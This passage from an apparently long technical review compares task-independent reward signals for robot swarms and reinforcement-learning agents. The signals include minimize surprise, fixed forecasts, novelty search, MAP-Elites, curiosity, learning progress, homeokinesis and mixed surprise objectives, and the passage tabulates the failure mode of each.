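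The homing reward is no longer task-independent, because its formula rewards robots for seeking light when their charge is low, and the designer has to know that light marks the charger. The formula for the curiosity reward still includes no task, but the designers built the need to recharge into the environment by putting a charger in the arena and stopping the reward of any robot that ran out of power.

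If the designer adds a task reward, the prediction objective can also conflict with it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that adding an intrinsic reward, such as one for curiosity, changes the problem the agent is solving and, if the reward persists, may bias the agent away from the best solution to the original task.

Suppose a useful behaviour scores 1.0 on the task and 0.70 on prediction, while a lazier one scores 0.8 and 0.95. If both rewards have equal weight, the lazier behaviour has the higher total, 1.75 to 1.70. The useful one scores higher only if the weight on prediction is less than 0.8 times the weight on the task. A designer can reduce the prediction weight during training, so that prediction guides the early search but has little influence on the final choice. This requires a task reward that can rank the finished behaviours.

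*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes robots that get each goal from a tutor as a one-sentence command. The reward also includes expected information gain and motor entropy, which encourages varied movements. In the researchers' earlier maze experiments, combining these two terms significantly improved exploration. Curiosity can help such a robot learn what its actions do, but the tutor still sets its goals.

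The designer may also have to decide whether an agent should seek surprise or avoid it, depending on how random the environment is. Furutanpey and Dustdar aim to remove this choice with a single objective that lets one agent succeed in both the butterfly field and the maze, using the same reward weighting and training settings. If this works, the designer would not have to judge the environment in advance, but would still have no way to request a particular task.

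### Fixing what the robots predict

The designer can also steer the robots toward a particular pattern, as in the construction task, by fixing some or all of the predictor's outputs. These fixed predictions give the robots the built-in expectations that Friston's reply to the dark-room problem relies on.

Kaiser and Hamann wanted the robots to form lines, so they made every robot predict that the two cells ahead and the two behind would be occupied. At first they left the other ten outputs free, but later they fixed those to predict empty cells.

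The fitness formula shows what this changes. Each prediction earns 1 − |p − s|, which equals the sensor reading s if the forecast p is fixed at 1, and 1 − s if it is fixed at 0. Let u be the average share of the four cells ahead and behind that are occupied, and v the average share of the other ten. With all 14 outputs fixed, fitness becomes

F = (4u + 10(1 − v)) / 14

The formula no longer contains a forecast, so the designer can remove the predictor. It is now a task reward, computed from sensor readings, for having neighbours ahead and behind but nowhere else.

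With only the first four outputs fixed, fitness is instead

F = (4u + 10A) / 14

where A is the prediction accuracy for the ten free outputs. Four fourteenths of the score, or 29%, now reward the designer's pattern directly, and the rest still rewards prediction.

A dense crowd shows why the difference matters. A robot in the middle of one has all 14 cells occupied, so u and v are both 1. With four fixed outputs, the predictor can learn to forecast neighbours in the other ten cells too, and the robot scores 1. With all 14 fixed, it scores only 4/14, or 0.29. The results for 50 runs per setting follow this logic:

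| Grid | Fixed outputs | Lines | Groups | Other patterns | Median fitness | Spinning robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | none | 20% | 72% | 8% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 15 by 15 | 4 | 36% | 64% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 15 by 15 | 14 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 20 by 20 | none | 25% | 6% | 69% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 20 by 20 | 4 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 20 by 20 | 14 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.61 |

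The last column gives the average score of robots that spin at random positions and predict "empty" wherever the designer has not fixed a 1. On the smaller grid, where crowds form easily, fixing four outputs did not change the mix of patterns significantly. On the larger grid, where crowds are rare, fixing the same four outputs almost guaranteed lines but also made the search harder, so Kaiser and Hamann had to raise the mutation rate from 0.1 to 0.3 before fitness converged.

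Fixing the forecasts helped the search find better-scoring behaviour, as it did in the construction task. On the smaller grid, median fitness was 0.85 with all 14 outputs fixed and 0.71 when the predictor could learn the same forecasts but did not have to.

With all outputs fixed, the lines were also more complete. A median of 67% of robots were in lines on the smaller grid and 89% on the larger one, compared with 49% and 65% in the unsteered runs that formed lines.

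The forecasts could not specify which way the lines should run, because the sensors turn with the robot and give the same readings for a horizontal line as for a vertical one. Kaiser and Hamann therefore changed the shape of the grid while keeping all 14 outputs fixed.

On a grid 11 cells wide and 18 high, nine horizontal lines of 11 robots can wrap around the grid, with an empty row between neighbouring lines and only one robot left over. Vertical lines fit much less well. Horizontal lines dominated in 42% of runs and vertical lines in 4%. In the rest, the robots formed a maze-like mixture. In the retest from new starting positions, 52% of the network pairs usually produced horizontal lines and none usually produced vertical ones.

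On a grid 25 cells wide and 8 high, vertical lines dominated in 32% of runs and horizontal lines in only 16%, even though horizontal lines allow a slightly higher score. Four horizontal lines of 25 use all 100 robots, while 12 vertical lines of 8 leave four over. Kaiser and Hamann suggest that the shorter lines are easier to form. A designer who steers with the shape of the arena therefore has to consider which behaviours the search can easily find as well as which score best.

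Fixed forecasts are an alternative to a hand-written task reward, since both require the designer to describe the result. Kaiser and Hamann compared the two as ways to gather robots into groups. One version fixed all 14 forecasts at "occupied". The other rewarded robots for being close to the swarm's centre at the end of the trial. Both produced groups in every run, and each run took about 23 minutes, less than half the time of an ordinary run with a predictor.

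| Grid | Reward | One crowd | Separate clusters | Loose grouping | Median share of robots in the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | Fixed forecasts | 76% | 16% | 8% | 98% |
| 15 by 15 | Distance to centre | 82% | 12% | 6% | 96% |
| 20 by 20 | Fixed forecasts | 26% | 66% | 8% | 94% |
| 20 by 20 | Distance to centre | 60% | 32% | 8% | 78% |

A user who wants clusters on the larger grid would need roughly 35 minutes on average with fixed forecasts, compared with 15 hours when picking from unsteered runs. The 35 minutes covers about one and a half runs, the average needed at a success rate of 66%. The resulting clusters would also include more of the swarm.

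A user who wants a single crowd would do better with the hand-written reward there. A robot inside a small cluster can have the same sensor readings as one inside a large crowd, so the fixed forecasts barely distinguish the two. The hand-written reward distinguishes them by using the distance to the centre, but calculating that distance requires every robot's position, whereas each robot can check fixed forecasts with its own sensors. Fixed forecasts bring a higher share of robots into the pattern, but that measure favours them because it counts robots with many close neighbours, which is what those forecasts reward.

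Fixed forecasts also require the designer to know what the robots' sensors should read once the behaviour is in place, and require those readings to stay constant. They can therefore work for a line or a crowd. A robot that leaves its charger, does some work and returns when its battery runs low has no single set of correct readings, so the designer would have to specify how the forecasts should change along the way.

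## Would rewarding novelty, surprise or learning progress work better?

Designers who do not want to describe the task, even through fixed forecasts, can replace prediction accuracy with another task-independent signal. Most alternatives keep the robot from staying parked, but each fails in its own way, and none rewards usefulness. The best choice depends mainly on how much the environment changes by itself and on whether the user wants one finished behaviour or a collection of behaviours to search.

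### Novelty search on the same grid

Novelty search scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviours the search has already produced. Kaiser and Hamann tried it on their 100 grid robots, with the same actor network, population size and number of generations as minimize surprise. It needs no predictor. The designer describes each behaviour by a list of numbers, b, and the score is

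novelty(x) = (1/10) × Σ ‖b(x) − b(k)‖

The sum covers the ten candidates that behave most like x, chosen from the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. Each candidate has a 2% chance of entering the archive.

The results depend heavily on what b contains. In one version, b was a single number, the robots' average distance from the centre of the swarm at the end of the trial. Swarms with very different shapes can have the same average distance, so this version could not reward those differences in shape. On the 15-by-15 grid, 0.4% of its candidates formed lines. In the other version, b held the average reading of each of the 14 sensors, and 10% of candidates formed lines.

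The table compares the sensor version with minimize surprise, using 50 runs of each. "Groups" again combines aggregation, clustering and loose grouping.

| Grid | Method | Kinds of pattern, out of eight | Groups | Lines | Pairs | Random dispersion | Lattices and squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 by 15 | Novelty search | 7 | 72% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 1% |
| 15 by 15 | Minimize surprise | 6 | 72% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
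| 20 by 20 | Novelty search | 8 | 51% | 9% | 4% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 20 by 20 | Minimize surprise | 4 | 6% | 25% | 27% | 42% | 0% |

Novelty search found more kinds of pattern, but its rows cover all 250,000 candidates, while the rows for minimize surprise cover only the 50 winners. Based on the percentages, 50 novelty-search candidates drawn at random would include an average of about 6.3 kinds on the smaller grid and 5.4 on the larger one. The advantage in variety therefore almost disappears on the smaller grid but remains on the larger one.

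Minimize surprise produced better-formed patterns than novelty search. Its winners had about 82% of their robots in the main pattern on the smaller grid and 63% on the larger one, averaged over all runs. Kaiser reports medians of 46% and 50% for the novelty-search candidates. Minimize surprise's lead over the version of novelty search based on distance from the centre was significant only on the smaller grid.

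This comparison disadvantages novelty search, which isn't designed to improve a behaviour and whose candidates include the random networks it started from. When Kaiser picked out the 50 best-formed swarms, the median rose to 100%. But most of these swarms were groups, and they covered four fewer kinds of pattern than the full set on each grid. The candidates therefore include excellent swarms, but someone has to pick them out from the rest.

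That may be acceptable to a user who can recognise a good pattern automatically. One novelty-search run took about 26.5 minutes, roughly half as long as a run of minimize surprise, and its 5,000 candidates typically included seven or eight of the nine patterns in Kaiser's thesis. A run of minimize surprise produces one finished swarm, and the user cannot choose its pattern.

### Keeping the best predictor of each kind

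The MAP-Elites algorithm searches for both variety and quality. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, and the algorithm keeps the best candidate it has found for each cell. It creates a new candidate by mutating a randomly chosen stored one, then puts the new candidate in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate. A mediocre candidate can therefore survive if its behaviour is unusual.

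Kaiser used the swarm's average sensor readings at the end of a trial to define the cells, and prediction accuracy to decide which candidate was best. She divided the 14 sensors into three sets of two and two sets of four, then counted how many in each set usually detected a robot, which gave 3³ × 5² = 675 cells. One run tested 250,000 candidates, the same number as 50 runs of minimize surprise.

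The ten runs on each grid filled a median of at least 95% of the cells and found about eight of the nine patterns. Kaiser then compared the 50 most accurate swarms from one run with the 50 winners of minimize surprise. The swarms from the run formed seven kinds of pattern on each grid, about as well as the winners did. They also predicted better on the smaller grid, but high scores were easier to get because the algorithm scored each candidate on its worst of three trials instead of its worst of ten.

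Kaiser concludes that this combination outperformed both other methods. The result is promising, but the comparison uses only one run per grid. Average accuracy across the filled cells was only 0.64, well below the 0.75 that spinning robots would score on the larger grid, which means that many of the 675 swarms are of little use even as predictors.

Kaiser calls the approach fully task-independent, but chose the sensor sets to match symmetries in the nine patterns already known. Treating every sensor separately would have given 16,384 cells. The approach also needs far more trials than physical robots could manage, so the later experiments returned to ordinary minimize surprise.

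### Curiosity and the noisy television

Reinforcement learning researchers have more often rewarded the opposite of minimize surprise. A curious agent earns its prediction error:

reward = |p − s|

Here p is the forecast and s is the reading, as in the swarm's fitness formula. The agent goes where its forecasts are wrong. As the predictor learns from the readings there, the error falls and the agent moves elsewhere. Fickinger and colleagues list work by Schmidhuber from 1991 as an early example, and they also list deep-learning versions by Pathak and colleagues (2017) and Burda and colleagues (2018).

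An agent rewarded for prediction error soon stops getting reward in a dark room, but it can keep getting reward from anything it can't learn to predict. If a lamp alternates between on and off, the agent can learn the pattern, and the reward then stops. A lamp that switches at random gives the agent an average reward of 0.5 per step forever. Schmidhuber's example was an agent that gets stuck watching static on a television, and this failure is now known as the noisy-TV problem.

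Fickinger and colleagues show how strong this attraction can be. The entropy of an agent's observations has two parts:

H(observations) = average noise within each place + H(places visited)

They prove that an agent maximising this total spends time in each place in proportion to eʰ, where h is the noise there. Suppose a building has three plain rooms, where h is zero, and one room with a screen of ten pixels that turn black or white at random. In the room with the screen, h is 10 ln 2, so eʰ is 1,024, compared with 1 in each plain room. The agent therefore spends 1,024/1,027 of its time, or 99.7%, in the room with the screen.

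An agent that minimises the same total picks one plain room and stays there, which makes both parts zero. The noisy television and the dark room are therefore opposite versions of the same problem. Both rewards depend on how unpredictable the observations are, and neither depends on whether the agent can learn or change anything.

Fickinger and colleagues observed both failures in one experiment, using simulated four-room mazes in which some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The lights distracted agents using RND, Burda's novelty-seeking method, from exploring. SMiRL agents stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

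### Rewarding the fall in error

One remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which a predictor improves:

reward = error before learning − error after learning

A lamp that is always on gives the agent no reward once the predictor has learned it. The random lamp gives no reward either, because its prediction error stays at 0.5. The alternating lamp gives a total reward of 0.5 as its error falls to zero, so the agent prefers the one lamp it can still learn to predict. *Predictive Processing in Cognitive Robotics* (2021) describes a simulated robot that sets its own goals and pursues those for which low-level prediction error is falling fastest.

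In *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Achiam and Sastry start from an ideal reward, the divergence between the true probabilities of what happens next and the model's. An agent does not know the true probabilities, so they derive surprisal and learning progress as approximations. For a lamp that is on or off at random with equal probability, a perfect model has zero divergence, but surprisal is still one bit per step because it includes noise that no model can remove. Both approximations led to efficient exploration on several hard control benchmarks, and surprisal was the more robust, beating other methods on a wide range of tasks. Surprisal approximates the ideal reward well when there is little noise, so these results may not carry over to an environment with a source of unpredictable images, such as a television.

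Learning progress is harder to measure than error because it is a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose a robot compares its error rate on the random lamp over two successive windows of 50 steps. By chance alone, the measured rate will fall by at least 0.1 about one time in six. A skill that really improves by 0.02 per window would be hard to detect amid that noise. The reward also runs out when nothing learnable is left, so it cannot keep an agent doing a job.

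The swarm experiments could not reward learning progress without changes, because their predictors do not learn during a trial. If the predictors did learn, and evolution still set their starting values, selection would favour those that start out badly wrong, since they have the most room to improve.

### Homeokinesis

Der, Martius and Herrmann's homeostasis method, which trains a controller and predictor directly on prediction error, also favours rest. *A General Approach to Self-Organization* (Der and Martius, 2011) explains that a controller trained to keep things under control learns to suppress the effects of disturbances, so the robot has no drive to explore.

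Their alternative, homeokinesis, still trains the predictor on ordinary prediction error, but trains the controller on a quantity called the time-loop error. The robot calculates it in three steps:

1. It reads x, acts, and reads x′ one step later.
2. It works backwards through its own model to find the earlier reading, x̂, that would have led to x′.
3. It takes the squared difference between x̂ and the reading it really had, x.

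For one sensor and small errors, this comes to

time-loop error = (prediction error / J)²

where J is how strongly the next reading depends on the current one through the robot's response. Smith, Dharmadi and colleagues (2020), in *The DIAMOND Model*, give the version for many sensors.

Dividing the prediction error by J penalises rest. If a nearly motionless robot has a prediction error of 0.01 and a J of 0.05, its time-loop error is (0.01/0.05)², or 0.04. An active robot with a prediction error of 0.1 and a J of 1 has a time-loop error of only 0.01, so it scores better even though its prediction error is ten times larger. The controller cannot keep lowering the time-loop error by responding more strongly, because the motion becomes chaotic and the predictions fail. *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* (Der and Martius, 2016)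 therefore describes the error as a balance between predictability and sensitivity.

*Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors* (2013) derives a learning rule from information theory. In the one-dimensional case, this rule changes the controller in the same way as homeokinesis, though at a different speed, so homeokinesis is less arbitrary than it may look.

The resulting behaviour is far livelier than that of the swarms. In *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, Der (2008) applied the method to simulated bodies without building in any knowledge of them. The bodies sensed only their own joint angles. A four-legged "dog" started out doing nothing, and after about an hour it was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. When the dog was held in the air, its legs began to swing in coordination, although the units driving them could influence each other only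 through the body. A snake in a narrow pit coiled, rotated and sometimes flung itself out. Two humanoids in a cramped arena appeared to wrestle.

None of these behaviours served a purpose. The dog climbed over low barriers, but Der notes that it often turned back because getting across was not an aim. The movements also did not last, because the controller keeps changing as the robot moves. Der added a second network to make patterns last, and after 10 to 20 hours the humanoid repeated a smaller set of movements for longer. Der calls this result preliminary. The paper shows the behaviours in videos and pictures but does not count how often they occurred.

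Smith and colleagues stacked several homeokinetic controllers, each treating the one below as its environment, and had a four-wheeled robot explore hilly ground. The robot covered more of the terrain with more layers, but always less than half of it. In another test, a spherical robot with one layer mostly followed the wall, while one with three layers explored the arena.

### Seeking and avoiding surprise

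Since the noisy television and the dark room are opposite failures, it seems natural to reward both seeking and avoiding surprise. Simply adding the rewards does not work if both use the same model. With a weight w on avoiding surprise, the sum is

w log p − (1 − w) log p = (2w − 1) log p

If w is above one half, the agent still only avoids surprise, and if w is below one half, it only seeks surprise. Berseth and colleagues avoided this problem in HauntedHouse by using separate records for novelty and familiarity. Other methods pursue the two aims at different times.

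Fickinger and colleagues' method, *Adversarial surprise*, has two policies that take turns controlling one body. The Control policy receives a reward of log p for each observation, as in SMiRL. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's total reward in the following turn, which encourages it to leave the agent where Control will have difficulty making observations predictable.

A television is no longer a good place for Explore to stop if Control can walk away from it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if Control can always reach a quiet state in exactly T steps, Explore's best strategy brings the agent within T steps of every state. The guarantee is strong when turns are short. But in a small building with long turns, every room may be within T steps of the entrance hall, so the agent might satisfy the guarantee without leaving the hall.

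In the four-room mazes, the agent visited every room during training. Its two policies also learned to counter each other. Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to return to the flickering lights, and Control then learned to lock the door. The agent outscored four other methods in three of four Atari games, without being trained on the game score. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding surprise means avoiding cars.

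*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) replaces the contest with a fixed schedule. The agent practises one set of skills for seeking surprise in the first half of each episode and another for avoiding it in the second half. After 2 million steps without a task, the agent trains for 100,000 steps on a task reward, so its scores show how well the task-free training prepared it.

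This agent scored higher overall than CIC, the surprise-seeking method Zhao and colleagues built it on, across 12 tasks for simulated walkers and a robot arm. The gain came mostly from a four-legged robot, which scored 911 at standing, compared with 717 under CIC. A two-legged robot ran no better than it had under CIC. The agent also beat adversarial surprise on 11 of the 12 tasks. Training one set of skills on both aims gave poor results, which supports keeping the aims apart. The timetable does not depend on the agent's situation, so the agent practises calming things down even when nothing is happening.

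Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose. At the start of each episode, their surprise-adaptive agent decides whether to earn log p or −log p for every state. At the end, it rates the choice by

feedback = |H − H(random)| / H(random)

where H is the entropy of the states it visited and H(random) is the entropy for an agent that moves at random. Suppose random movement gives an entropy of 10, avoiding surprise lowers it to 4, and seeking surprise raises it to 12. The feedback is 0.6 for avoiding and 0.2 for seeking, so the agent will mostly avoid surprise, while occasionally testing the alternative. The idea is that an agent which changes its entropy a lot must have some control over its environment.

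The agent settled on seeking surprise in the maze, where it found the exit, and on avoiding surprise in Tetris, where it survived. An agent that always sought surprise, or always avoided it, would not have solved both. In a simplified version of Freeway, the agent did nearly as well as one trained on the score.

But the direction with the larger effect is not always the useful one. On the small butterfly field, where random movement already leaves little disorder to remove, the agent learned to avoid butterflies. It also avoided them on the large field when Hugessen and colleagues filled it with butterflies, and at medium densities it switched back and forth. It caught nearly all of them only when they were scarce. These results do not fit their conclusion that the agent earns high rewards in all the purpose-built environments.

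This rule would probably fail with a noisy television as well. An agent that can walk up to a screen and stay there can raise its entropy far above a random walker's, and the feedback would register this as control. Furutanpey and Dustdar's single objective would remove the choice of direction.

The table sets these signals beside the two that reward predictable or familiar conditions.

| Signal | Behaviour it favours | Typical failure | Best-suited environment |
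|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy (minimize surprise) | Steady or repetitive behaviour | Parking, circling, agreeing on a wrong answer | One where the useful behaviour is also the easiest to predict |
| Familiar states (SMiRL) | Keeping conditions as they are | Inactivity in quiet surroundings | One with disorder that the agent can reduce |
| Novelty search | Behaviour unlike anything found before | Badly formed behaviours; differences missing from the description go unrewarded | A fast simulation with an automatic test for good results |
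| MAP-Elites with prediction accuracy | The most predictable behaviour of each kind | Many trials; cells that reflect what the designer already knows | A fast simulation where the designer knows which differences matter |
| Prediction error | Going where forecasts fail | Watching a noisy television | A quiet one with much to discover |
| Learning progress | Practising whatever the predictor is currently learning | Chance improvements; no reward once learning ends | One that mixes learnable events with noise |
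| Time-loop error (homeokinesis) | Active, coordinated movement | Movements that do not last and serve no goal | An unfamiliar body in close contact with its surroundings |
| Adversarial surprise | Finding disorder, then escaping or controlling it | Unstable training, according to Hugessen and colleagues | One with noisy places and quiet ones within reach |
| Mixture of surprises | Separate skills for exploring and for calming things down | A timetable that ignores the situation | One with an unknown amount of noise, where a task reward will follow |
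| Surprise-adaptive reward | Whichever direction changes entropy more | Choosing the useless direction | One with an unknown amount of noise, where the larger effect is also the useful one |
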